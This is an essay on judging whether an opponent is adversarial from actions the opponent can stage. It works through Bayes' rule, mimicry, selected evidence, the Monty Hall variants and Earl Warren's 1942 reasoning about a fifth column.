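# Judging whether an opponent is adversarial from actions the opponent can stage

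## The question and the arithmetic of revising a belief

People often have to decide how far to trust someone whose aims they cannot see, as when a lender meets a new borrower or a negotiator meets a new delegation. They rely mainly on the other side's conduct, which is ordinarily good evidence of aims. Conduct becomes harder to interpret when the other side knows it is being watched, because a person who means harm can then act as a harmless person would to gain trust. Judging whether an opponent is adversarial under these conditions means revising a probability in light of an action that the opponent may have chosen to influence the revision. Most of the tools for this come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Epistemology contributes an account of how evidence bears on belief, and laboratory experiments show how people behave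 when they face the problem for money.

### The partner example

A small example shows most of the difficulty. A player has a small deal and then a large one to do with a new partner, who is either honest or adversarial. The player initially assigns probability p to the partner being adversarial. An honest partner always delivers on the small deal. An adversarial partner can cheat on it and gain 0.25, or deliver and gain nothing. The player sees whether the partner delivered, then either trusts the partner with the large deal or refuses.

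| Large deal | Player trusts | Player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is honest | player gains 1 | player gets 0 |
| Partner is adversarial | player loses 1, adversary gains 1 | both get 0 |

The small deal does not affect the player's payoff, so it matters to the player only as evidence. Suppose that, when deciding, the player believes the partner is adversarial with probability q. Trusting then earns (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q on average, which is better than the zero from refusing only if q is below one half. With p = 0.6 and no further evidence, q is also 0.6, so trusting loses 0.2 on average and the player should refuse.

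A partner who cheats on the small deal must be adversarial, since honest partners never cheat. Delivery is harder to interpret because some adversaries deliver in order to appear honest, which is called mimicry. How strongly a delivery suggests honesty depends on the mimicry rate m, the probability that an adversary delivers.

### Types and the common prior

For its first decades, game theory had no satisfactory way to handle a number like p. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi complained that the existing theory dealt almost entirely with games in which everyone knows the rules, including what everyone else wants. He blamed the slow progress on an infinite regress. A player's choice depends on what the player expects the other side to want (a first-order expectation), on what the player thinks the other side expects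 about the player (second-order), on what the player thinks the other side thinks about that, and so on. In the partner example, an adversary deciding whether to deliver has to consider how suspicious the player is, and the player, looking at a delivery, has to consider how suspicious the adversary took the player to be.

Harsanyi avoided the problem by imagining a lottery before the game begins, in which chance draws each participant from a population of possible participants of different "types". A type covers everything private about a participant that affects the game: what they want, what resources they have, and how much they know about the others. Participants learn only their own type, but they all know the probabilities of the draw. Harsanyi called these probabilities the "basic probability distribution"; they are now usually called the common prior. His example was a price war between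 two firms, where neither knew the other's costs or finances, or how much the other had found out.

Treating the opponent's type as a draw from one known distribution turns ignorance of whom a player faces into ignorance of how the draw came out. Game theory could already handle that kind of ignorance, which is like a card player's ignorance of the other hands at the table. The regress also stops causing trouble, because anyone who knows the distribution can calculate what each type would believe, what each type would believe about the others' beliefs, and as many further layers as the problem needs.

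In the partner example, the lottery yields an adversary with probability p and an honest partner with probability 1 − p. The partner knows the result, but the player knows only p. The partner also knows that the player starts from p, which helps an adversary judge precisely how much suspicion there is to overcome.

The lottery can be imaginary. Harsanyi argued that people who act on their own subjective probabilities will use them exactly as they would use known frequencies of the same size, so they would make the same decisions in the imagined lottery as in the real situation. The common prior is what an outsider would assign if they had all the information the participants share and none that any participant holds privately.

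The stronger assumption is that the two sides start from the same prior probabilities. They may not, since an adversary might mistake a distrustful player for a trusting one. Harsanyi returned to this the following year in the last part of the work, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*. He argued that one should assume a common prior unless the situation gives special reasons against it, and showed that the theory could also accommodate players whose probabilities fit no single distribution. A common prior is a sensible default for the partner example because it limits the disagreement between the two sides to one private fact, the partner's type.

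### One update

Bayes' rule gives the revision itself, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

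The prior odds are the odds before the player sees the action, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio here is the probability that an adversary would deliver, divided by the probability that an honest partner would.

Suppose the player believes that adversaries deliver on small deals 20% of the time. Honest partners always deliver, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/1 = 0.2. A delivery lowers the odds that the partner is an adversary from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Counting partners gives the same answer. Among 100 partners, 60 are adversaries and 40 are honest. Twelve of the adversaries and all 40 honest partners deliver, so 12 of the 52 who deliver are adversaries. Trusting one of the 52 earns 1 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.54 on average, so a player who would have refused before the delivery now trusts.

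The odds form also separates a player's prior from the strength of the evidence, which people tend to confuse when they argue about a suspect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people with different priors can still agree about how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence. Suppose a second player, more suspicious than the first, starts with a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9. A delivery cuts the odds to 1.8, which lowers the probability only to 0.64, so this player still refuses. Yet both players agree that the delivery divides the odds of an adversary by five.

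That ratio determines how strongly the action counts as evidence. A delivery counts in the partner's favour only to the extent that adversaries deliver less often than honest partners do. One delivery would prove honesty if no adversary delivered, but if every adversary did, the ratio would be 1 and the delivery would leave the player's belief at 0.6.

### Why both outcomes cannot raise suspicion

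Before the small deal takes place, the player can work out both possible posteriors and average them, weighting each by the probability of the action that would lead to it. The average always equals the prior. Write A for "the partner is adversarial" and D for "the partner delivers":

P(A) = P(A and D) + P(A and not D)

P(A) = P(D) × P(A given D) + P(not D) × P(A given not D)

The first line is true because the partner either delivers or does not, and the second follows from the definition of conditional probability. In the example, the player expects a delivery with probability 0.52 and a cheat with probability 0.48. With the 0.23 left unrounded, 0.52 × 0.23 + 0.48 × 1 is 0.6 again.

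The player's current probability that the opponent is adversarial is the average of the probabilities the player would hold after a delivery and after a cheat, weighted by the chance of each. If a cheat would raise the probability, a delivery must therefore lower it, and the two changes must be equal once multiplied by their chances. Here a delivery has a 52% chance and lowers the probability by 0.37, while a cheat has a 48% chance and raises it by 0.40, so both products are about 0.19. Someone who is nearly sure of seeing an action can therefore learn very little from seeing it, and would have to learn a great deal from not seeing it.

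Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality, gave the rule its informal name in Read the Sequences' *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the reasoning against them in 1631. An evil life was taken as proof of guilt, and so was a good life, since witches take care to seem virtuous. Fear in prison was proof of guilt, and so was calm. Spee could see the fault because he had sat with many of the accused and had seen every branch of the argument used. Anyone at a single trial heard only one branch, which may have sounded reasonable, since witches, if they existed, would have had a motive to look virtuous. But that motive can raise the likelihood ratio to 1 at most, where good conduct is no evidence either way. To get a ratio above 1, the accusers would have had to hold that witches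 lead good lives more often than innocent women do, and then an evil life should have counted towards acquittal. Yudkowsky connects this with the scientific habit of writing predictions down in advance. The player can do the same before the small deal by recording what a delivery and a cheat would each mean, and checking that the two do not point the same way.

The error has had worse consequences since. In early 1942 many Americans feared a "fifth column" of hidden enemy supporters among people of Japanese descent on the West Coast, although none had committed any known sabotage. Warren (1942), in *California Attorney General Earl Warren*, called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it as evidence that the saboteurs were waiting for an appointed date. Two days earlier, President Roosevelt had signed the order that allowed the military to exclude people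 from the coast, and the army went on to remove more than 100,000. According to the National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter from a later federal commission's report, the government conceded throughout that it had no evidence of sabotage or espionage by these people at the time of the order. Kenneth Ringle of Naval Intelligence, who had worked among them, estimated that about 3% were potential saboteurs or agents, and thought the authorities could identify them individually.

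The arithmetic supports part of Warren's inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of no fifth column is 0.5, of a hasty one 0.3 and of a patient one 0.2, and that a hasty one would certainly have struck by now. A quiet winter then rules out the hasty one and raises the probability of a patient one from 0.2 to 0.29, so Warren could fairly have grown more confident that any sabotage still to come was "timed". But the probability that any fifth column exists falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Warren might have replied that a patient fifth column is so much more dangerous than a hasty one that the quiet was bad news on balance. That position is coherent, but it implies that a few early acts of sabotage would have been reassuring, and it is hard to believe that Warren would have been reassured by them.

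The averaging rule gives the player only limited protection. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result truthfully. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she finds guilt and innocence equally likely for these 60 and convicts them all. She knows the other 40 are innocent. Her average belief in guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as the averaging rule requires, but she convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

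Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is the only limit that Bayes' rule places on the spread of a rational person's beliefs. Someone who controls the evidence cannot shift the average belief, but can often make it more likely that the belief leads to the decision they want. An adversarial partner can do something similar, and the player is in one respect worse off than the judge, because the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose, while the player sees only a delivery and has to guess the mimicry rate behind it.

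### Where the 20% comes from

In many uses of Bayes' rule, the likelihoods are stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor reading a diagnostic test, who can look up how often the test is positive in people with and without the disease. Those rates don't change because doctors start acting on the results. In the partner example, the likelihood that an honest partner delivers is just as stable, since honest partners deliver by definition, but adversaries choose how often they deliver, which is the 20%.

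Suppose the player took the figure from experience at a time when nobody awarded large deals based on small ones. Delivering earned an adversary nothing then, so most of them cheated and took the 0.25. Once the player begins to trust partners who deliver, an adversary who cheats still gets 0.25 but loses any chance of the large deal, while one who delivers gets 1. Adversaries who understand the new policy will all deliver.

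A player who keeps using the old figure is updating naively, applying Bayes' rule as if the opponent did not adjust to the player's inference. This player arrives at 0.23 after every delivery, trusts everyone, and expects to earn 0.54 each time. But 60 partners in 100 are still adversaries, so the player loses an average of 0.2 each time. The averaging rule does not protect the player, because it guarantees only that beliefs average to the prior under the player's own estimate of how partners act, and that estimate is now wrong. The only warning is that every partner delivers, when the old figure implied that about half would. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi made exploiting an opponent's erroneous beliefs a problem for the theory to analyse.

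Assuming a mimicry rate of 100% instead of 20% helps the player only temporarily. At 100%, a delivery is not evidence either way, so the probability stays at 0.6 and the player refuses everyone. Adversaries then earn nothing by delivering, so they go back to cheating for 0.25, and a delivery becomes excellent evidence of honesty again. The mimicry rate and the player's best response to a delivery depend on each other, so the player has to work them out together.

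## Estimating how likely each type was to act as it did

It is easier to work out the mimicry rate and the player's response together after solving a simpler problem, in which the other side follows a fixed rule that the player knows. Even then, the player can make a mistake by misdescribing the evidence. The evidence is that the partner chose to deliver, or chose to show a certain letter of reference, so the likelihood has to be the probability of that choice. Many people instead use the probability that the goods arrived or that the letter is genuine, which can reverse the decision.

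### One open door and three hosts

The standard illustration is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1. The host then opens door 2, which turns out to be empty, and offers to let the contestant switch to door 3. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, from Read the Sequences, gives three rules the host might be following. The table shows how likely the host was, under each rule, to open door 2 and reveal no prize.

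| Host's rule | If the prize is behind door 1 | If behind door 2 | If behind door 3 | Probability that door 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens a losing door that the contestant did not pick | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always opens door 2, whatever is behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens a losing door only if the contestant has picked the prize | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three locations start out equally likely, so their posterior probabilities are proportional to the three likelihoods in each row. In the first row these are 1/2, 0 and 1, which makes door 3 twice as likely as door 1. The 1/2 is there because the host chooses at random between the two losing doors when the contestant has picked the prize. The contestant should switch with the first host, can do either with the second, and should stay with the third. Door 2 is empty in all three cases, and a contestant who uses only that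 fact will always think the two remaining doors equally likely, which is right only for the second host.

The familiar answer, to switch and win two times in three, therefore depends on assumptions that the usual wording of the puzzle leaves out. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* lists them, and one is that when the host has two losing doors to choose from, he is equally likely to open either. If he opens door 2 whenever he can, the 1/2 in the first row becomes 1, and switching gains nothing. If he avoids door 2 whenever he can, he opens it only when the prize is behind door 3.

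People often reach the right answer to the Monty Hall problem through faulty reasoning. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis criticise a popular shortcut in which the opened door's share of the probability passes to the other door that the host could have opened. They test it on a host who opens one of the two unpicked doors at random and happens not to reveal the prize. The shortcut still favours switching, but this host had an even chance of opening that door whether the prize was behind the contestant's door or the remaining one, so the two locations are equally likely. They would rather teach people to ask how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

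*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) describes how Hall demonstrated the third rule in July 1991. Playing against Hall under the standard rule, Tierney won four cars in ten rounds by staying and eight in ten by switching. Hall then reread the puzzle and noticed that nothing in it obliged him to offer a switch. He won eight rounds in a row by opening Tierney's door at once if it was a loser and offering a switch only if it was the winner, so an offer proved that Tierney already had the car. The statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that, strictly, nobody could answer the question without knowing the host's motivation. A contestant who doesn't know which type of host they face also needs a prior over the types.

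The same mistake is possible with a die, as van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues show in *Robust probability updating* (2016). Someone rolls a fair die in secret and reports either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. On a 3 or a 4 both reports are true, and the person picks one at random. After the report "between 1 and 4", the probability of a 3 is 1/6, though most people would give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. In 6,000 rolls, this report occurs about 3,000 times. A 3 comes up about 1,000 times but leads to this report only about 500 times. The mistake comes from applying Bayes' rule to a list of possibilities that covers the roll but omits the choice of report, and van Ommen and colleagues see nothing wrong with the rule itself.

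They also suggest that a listener who does not know how the other person chooses pick the prediction that does best in the worst case, as though the other person were trying to make predicting as hard as possible. Under a standard way of scoring predictions, this again gives 1/6 for a 3, and in the Monty Hall problem it gives 1/3 for the contestant's door. The listener still has to know which reports are possible. The Monty Hall calculation applies to any host who must open an unpicked losing door, however he chooses when there are two, but not to Hall at his dining table, who was free not to open one.

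### Facts that someone has picked out

Anyone who decides which true facts to mention is in the host's position. Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the player thinks the two equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. According to Read the Sequences, the player's posterior could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those three tosses.

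If the speaker chose the three tosses before looking at them, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the speaker's rule was to mention every head, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the probability falls to 0.06. A third speaker wants the coin to look biased towards heads and will name three heads whenever there are at least three. The player then learns only that there were at least three heads, which happens 99.7% of the time with the coin that favours heads and 70% of the time with the other. The probability rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.59.

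*Deception by cherry picking* also gives a larger version of the example. Someone tosses a coin that favours tails 2,000 times and shows the player 100 of the tosses, of which 70 are heads. A player who takes the 100 for a random sample will count 40 more heads than tails and multiply the odds of a heads-biased coin by 2 to the power of 40, about a trillion. But even the tails-biased coin produces about 667 heads in 2,000 tosses, so a person who wants to mislead could assemble the same sample from either coin. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the player should stay at one half. The likelihood should account for the selection rule because the probability of being shown this sample depends on who chose it and how.

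A manipulator with less freedom to choose can do less damage. Suppose the 100 tosses had to be consecutive. The chance that any run of 100 tosses among the 2,000 contains at least 70 heads is less than one in a billion if the coin favours tails, but such a run almost certainly exists if it favours heads. Seeing one is therefore overwhelming evidence that the coin favours heads, even if the manipulator searched for the most misleading run.

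*Deception by cherry picking* proposes a general rule for such cases, as a conjecture and without a proof. It concerns the smallest amount by which a player should raise the log-odds of a hypothesis E when an adversary supplied the data:

smallest justified increase = log(P(data given E) / P(data given not E)) − length of the shortest description of the data − a constant.

With logarithms to base 2, the first term is the naive strength of the evidence in bits, here 40. Taken literally, the second term would include the outcomes of the 100 tosses, which alone need more than 80 bits, so even the consecutive run would provide no evidence. The rule makes better sense if the description covers only which tosses the adversary picked. There are 1,901 possible runs of 100 consecutive tosses, so naming one takes about 11 bits and leaves 29, or odds of about 500 million to one. Naming an arbitrary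 100 tosses out of 2,000 takes about 570 bits, far more than the 40 available. The two examples fit the conjecture on this interpretation but do not prove it, and the unspecified constant makes the conjecture hard to apply to small amounts of evidence.

Choosing when to stop gathering evidence is different from choosing what to show. Suppose someone keeps tossing a coin until heads are three ahead of tails and then reports every toss. The naive calculation gives odds of 8 to 1 for a heads-biased coin, and this is correct even though the person was waiting for that result. A heads-biased coin is certain to get three heads ahead eventually, while a tails-biased coin has only a one in eight chance of ever doing so, which again gives a ratio of 8. The decision to stop adds no information about the coin, because the player has seen everything the person saw when making it.

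In the partner example, suppose a partner with 200 past customers puts the player in touch with three satisfied ones. Nearly any partner could find three satisfied customers, so their praise is almost worthless as evidence. Praise from three customers the player picked at random from the full list would be much stronger evidence, even if they said the same things.

Players can also discount selected arguments too readily. Read the Sequences warns against dismissing any unwelcome argument just because an interested party selected it. A person who already knows both sides of a dispute has no reason to think that a new argument from one side leaves out some unknown fact in favour of the other, so they should give the argument its ordinary weight. Selection matters most when the player is hearing about something for the first time and from one side only. Courts deal with this by letting two opposed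 parties select the evidence, so that each has a motive to present what the other leaves out.

### The quiet winter of 1942

An opponent can also choose to do nothing, and the player has to ask how likely each type was to make that choice. Earl Warren's 1942 claim that the lack of sabotage was ominous became a textbook case after the psychologist Robyn Dawes used it in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988) as an example of fitting evidence to a hypothesis after the event. Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* quotes Dawes and adds a Bayesian criticism. A fifth column might well delay its sabotage. But however likely it is to stay quiet, quiet is more likely if there is no fifth column, so the quiet must raise the probability that none exists.

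That is correct, but it may not address what Warren meant. He may have more or less assumed that a fifth column existed and asked only whether it was hasty or patient.

The transcript supports this reading. In Dawes's account, a questioner points out the lack of sabotage, but in *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, Warren raises it himself, to answer people who took it to mean that the enemy had planned nothing. He had just said that the Axis powers had "unquestionably" planned sabotage for California. When the chairman suggested that saboteurs "would be fools to tip their hands now", Warren agreed, saying that sporadic sabotage would have put everyone on the alert and ruined the main attack. According to the history website Bunk, he was already warning of fifth columns in the spring of 1941, months before Pearl Harbor.

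The earlier calculation about Warren assumed that a hasty fifth column would certainly have struck by late February. A fairer one allows that a hasty column might not have struck by then, and that a patient one might have struck early by mistake. Suppose the prior probability is 0.5 that there was no fifth column, 0.25 that there was a patient one, and 0.25 that there was a hasty one. Suppose also that the probability of seeing no sabotage by late February is 1 if there was no column, 0.95 if there was a patient one, and 0.2 if there was a hasty one.

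| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no sabotage | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth column | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.635 |
| Patient fifth column | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 0.302 |
| Hasty fifth column | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.063 |

The entries in the table's fourth column add up to 0.7875, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. The probability of a fifth column of any kind falls from 0.5 to about 0.37, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, while the probability of a patient one rises from 0.25 to about 0.30. Both can happen because the probability of a hasty fifth column falls enough for the probabilities of the other two hypotheses to rise.

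Warren's growing fear of a timed attack therefore still makes sense with the less extreme numbers, because the chance that a fifth column, if there was one, was patient has risen from 50% to 83%. He could even have been right to think the situation more dangerous overall. With these numbers, expected damage rises if a patient column would do more than about 3.6 times the harm of a hasty one, which is not far-fetched for an attack coordinated with an air raid. Warren's answer to the chairman comes surprisingly close to accepting the awkward implication that a little early sabotage would have been good news.

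The quiet could only help to distinguish between kinds of fifth column, so his near certainty that one existed had to come from other evidence, which was poor.

Some of Warren's evidence was a set of maps. He had asked the district attorneys to mark land that Japanese people owned or occupied, and his statement listed what lay close by, including beaches, airfields, railways, highways, power lines, telephone lines and reservoirs. The list was so long that most farmers in a coastal county would live near something on it, and maps of Japanese holdings alone could not show whether other farmers lived any further away. Warren did offer two comparisons, both from Santa Barbara County. One was a valley with good farmland, no installations and no Japanese residents. The other was a coastal plain where, he said, Japanese people lived only beside places such as oil fields, the airport and the harbour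 entrance, and not on the equally attractive land in between. But he chose that county from all those that had sent him maps. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians' *Summary*, part of a later federal inquiry, mentions a better test by Morton Grodzins, an early analyst of the exclusion. Grodzins applied the army's social and geographical arguments to Italians on the West Coast and could make a case that was "equally compelling and meaningless".

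Warren also told the committee that he had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese person had ever given them information about disloyalty, and that none could recall one. He found this "almost unbelievable". Yet a few minutes earlier he had explained that local officers had instructions to leave subversion to the FBI. The National Park Service chapter recounts that Ringle of Naval Intelligence had built a network of informants among American-born Japanese and shared it with the FBI, and that many community leaders had volunteered information to federal agencies. Loyal people with information would often have gone to those agencies, so the lack of reports to local officials was weak evidence of disloyalty.

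There was better evidence about patient saboteurs, and it counted against their existence. A fifth column waiting for the day of an attack should act when the attack comes, yet there was no sabotage during the attack on Pearl Harbor. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for President Roosevelt, made this point at the time, writing that "[a]n attack is the proof of the pudding". A fifth column in California need not imply one in Hawaii, or the reverse. Still, the absence of sabotage at Pearl Harbor was much less likely if there was a patient column than if there was none, whereas the absence of sabotage in California was almost as likely with a patient column (0.95) as without one (1).

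Warren's theory set no date by which the attack had to come, so he could keep believing it through a longer quiet than he should have. In a later newspaper report, Santa Cruz Public Libraries' *Japs Must Be Watched Says Warren*, the governor of Nebraska objected that thousands of people had left the camps without causing any trouble. Warren replied that this was no proof, because "Axis warfare is timed". He was right that it wasn't proof, but it was further evidence against his theory, unless a fifth column would have been as likely as loyal citizens to stay quiet throughout.

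The army reviewed no individual cases before it removed people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, and the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians later found no documented act of espionage, sabotage or fifth-column activity there by an American citizen of Japanese ancestry or a resident Japanese alien. An unlikely hypothesis can be worth taking seriously and still be false, so that finding doesn't show what probability was reasonable in February 1942. But the intelligence services, working from much the same facts, had judged the danger small and controllable at the time.

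### Writing the likelihoods down

A player can avoid most of these errors by filling in a table before deciding what an action means. The first step is to list the types, one per row, separating adversaries by what they want and how long they will wait for it. Irving Mayfield, a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, did something similar in a 1943 memorandum described in the National Park Service chapter. He reasoned that a Japanese spy ring might consist only of ethnic Japanese, only of other people, or of both, and that American suspicion of the first group gave Japan a reason to rely on the second. Mainland courts convicted few people as illegal agents of Japan, and most of them were not ethnic Japanese. A player with a single row for "spies" would have missed that possibility.

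In the partner example, the 20% of adversaries who deliver might all be patient, while the other 80% are hasty and always cheat. The prior of 0.6 that the partner is an adversary then splits into 0.12 for a patient adversary and 0.48 for a hasty one.

| Type of partner | Prior | Chance of delivering | Chance of cheating | Posterior after a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
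| Patient adversary | 0.12 | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Hasty adversary | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A delivery lowers the probability of an adversary from 0.6 to 0.23, as before, but nearly doubles the probability of a patient adversary, from 0.12 to 0.23. This makes no difference in the original example, where the player would lose 1 on the large deal to either kind of adversary and should still trust. But if the player would lose more than about 3.3 to a patient adversary on the large deal, the player should refuse even after a delivery. Dividing adversaries into subtypes is useful when the subtypes would do different amounts of harm or act differently.

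The next entries are the probabilities of the action under each type, and the action has to include any choice the opponent made about what to show. It helps to fill in the other possible actions too, because each type's probabilities must add up to 1 across all of them. (The probabilities down the column for a single action need not add up to 1. In the fifth-column table, the chances of no sabotage add up to 2.15.) Suppose partners can deliver on time, deliver late or cheat. A suspicious player might feel 90% sure that a patient adversary would deliver on time to look reliable. After a late delivery, the same player might give a patient adversary a 50% chance of delivering late to test how much the player would put up with. Those figures already add up to 140%, so a player who writes them side by side has to lower at least one. This constraint makes the posteriors average out to the prior.

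Finally, the player should count each underlying cause once, however many times it shows up. On 12 February 1942, the columnist Walter Lippmann wrote in *The Fifth Column on the Coast* that the lack of important sabotage was a sign that the enemy was holding back a well-organised blow. Two days later General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, used the same reasoning in his recommendation to remove the Japanese population, and Warren followed on 21 February. Their agreement was little more evidence than any one of their opinions alone, though newspaper readers might have seen three experts reaching the same conclusion. Lippmann had discussed the subject with Warren, and DeWitt relied heavily on the region's politicians. All three were also interpreting the same lack of sabotage, at a time when many people believed a false story that a fifth column had assisted the attack on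 Pearl Harbor, which the Secretary of the Navy had helped to spread.

Counting the same cause repeatedly can also make a player too trusting. The 76 days between Pearl Harbor and Warren's testimony were quiet. A patient column under orders to wait would stay quiet on all of them because of the order, so the table should use the probability that such an order existed and held. If the player instead gave the column a separate 95% chance of staying quiet each day, its chance of staying quiet throughout would be about 2%, and the player could almost dismiss the possibility of one.

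## What a prior near one half changes

Once the player has estimated the likelihoods, the prior determines how much difference they make. People often say that evidence matters most when the prior is near one half. They may mean that beliefs move furthest, that decisions change most easily, or that an opponent gains most from keeping the player uninformed. Each of these can be true for a different reason, but none is true in every situation.

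### How far one action moves a belief

If L is the likelihood ratio of an action, Bayes' rule turns a prior p into a posterior of pL/(1 − p + pL). Subtracting p gives the shift:

shift = p(1 − p)(L − 1) / (1 − p + pL).

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the player is certain either way and largest when p is one half. Because p also appears in the denominator, the whole expression peaks at p = 1/(1 + √L) instead. The prior odds there are 1/√L, and multiplying them by L gives posterior odds of √L, so the largest shift moves a belief from below one half to an equal distance above it.

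| Prior | Shift when L = 2 | Shift when L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.158 |
| 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.590 |
| 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.634 |
| 0.41 | 0.172 | 0.523 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.452 |
| 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.368 |
| 0.90 | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Weak evidence shifts a player's probability that the opponent is adversarial most when the prior is near one half. The shift peaks at a prior of 0.41 and is almost as large at 0.5. For strong evidence of an adversary, the peak is well below one half. An action 20 times as likely from an adversary moves a player who starts at 0.18 much further than one who starts at 0.5, who has less room to move. Evidence of honesty has a likelihood ratio below 1, which puts the peak above one half. In the partner example, a delivery with a ratio of 0.2 has its largest effect at a prior of 0.69, where it lowers the probability by 0.38, compared with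 0.37 at a prior of 0.6.

The shift in log-odds, by contrast, is the same at every prior. An action with a ratio of 20 adds 4.3 bits whether it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.17 or from 0.5 to 0.95. Log-odds are better for adding up separate pieces of evidence, but probability is better for making decisions because the average payoff from trusting changes in proportion to it. The table holds L fixed, although an adversary who anticipates the update will mimic at a rate that depends on p.

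### A limit on movement

Before seeing the action, the player can also ask how far the belief should move on average. Call the posterior q. It averages to p, so

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p².

Since q lies between 0 and 1, q² is never larger than q, and its average is never larger than p. The average squared movement therefore cannot exceed p − p², which is p(1 − p). This limit peaks at 0.25 when the prior is one half and falls to 0.09 at a prior of 0.1 or 0.9. The average reaches the limit only if the action always settles the question. In the partner example, the average squared movement is 0.52 × 0.37² + 0.48 × 0.40², or about 0.15, and the limit is 0.24.

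The same limit applies to a whole sequence of actions. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) derives it from a Bayesian's inability to predict the direction in which their belief will next change. On average, the squared changes therefore add up to the square of the total change, so even a long record cannot keep making large changes to a rational player's belief indefinitely.

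Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test for overreaction. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p) and prove that a Bayesian's average squared movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. In their example, someone waits to see whether two fair coins both land heads, so the probability starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, a squared movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total squared movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 1/4 × 3/4 to 0.

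If someone starts at one half and eventually learns the truth, the squared changes in their probability should add up to 1/4 on average. The total can therefore exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, or the average would be too high. Twenty swings between 0.25 and 0.75 would produce a total of 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower the cutoff to 2.69, which eleven such swings would exceed. Someone applying the test needs only the sequence of probabilities, not knowledge of what the evidence was or how strongly it should have counted.

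When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on the betting market Betfair passed the test after the two researchers removed very rapid fluctuations. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found movement about five times the fall in uncertainty in a survey of Americans' wage expectations. People who overweight new evidence and people who neglect the prior both show excess movement, so the cause can't be identified from the excess alone. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A player whose belief is near one half and who receives a stream of weak hints is therefore likely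 to move too much.

A player could use the test to look for naive updating. The naive player in the partner example drops from 0.6 to 0.23 with every partner. Each drop has a squared movement of 0.136 but reduces uncertainty by only 0.062, and over many partners the gap would be obvious. But the test can't detect naive updating from a prior of one half, because the excess movement in a single step from p to q is (2p − 1)(p − q), which is zero when p is 1/2. A naive player who starts at one half and always drops to 0.17 passes, and Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who always moved from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass as well. Comparing the average posterior with the prior detects both errors.

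### Where the decision changes

How far a belief moves says little about whether the player should act differently. Suppose that trusting an honest partner gains G and trusting an adversary loses C. If the probability of an adversary is q, trusting earns (1 − q)G − qC on average, which is positive when

q < G / (G + C).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is one half in the partner example only because the gain and the loss are both 1. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.1.

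With a mimicry rate of 20%, a delivery divides the odds that the opponent is an adversary by five. When gain and loss are equal, this changes the decision from refusing to trusting for any prior between 0.5 and 0.83. When the loss is nine times the gain, it does so for priors between 0.1 and 0.36. In that case, a player who starts at 0.5 falls by 0.33, to 0.17, and should still refuse, while a player who starts at 0.15 falls by only 0.12, to 0.03, but should now trust.

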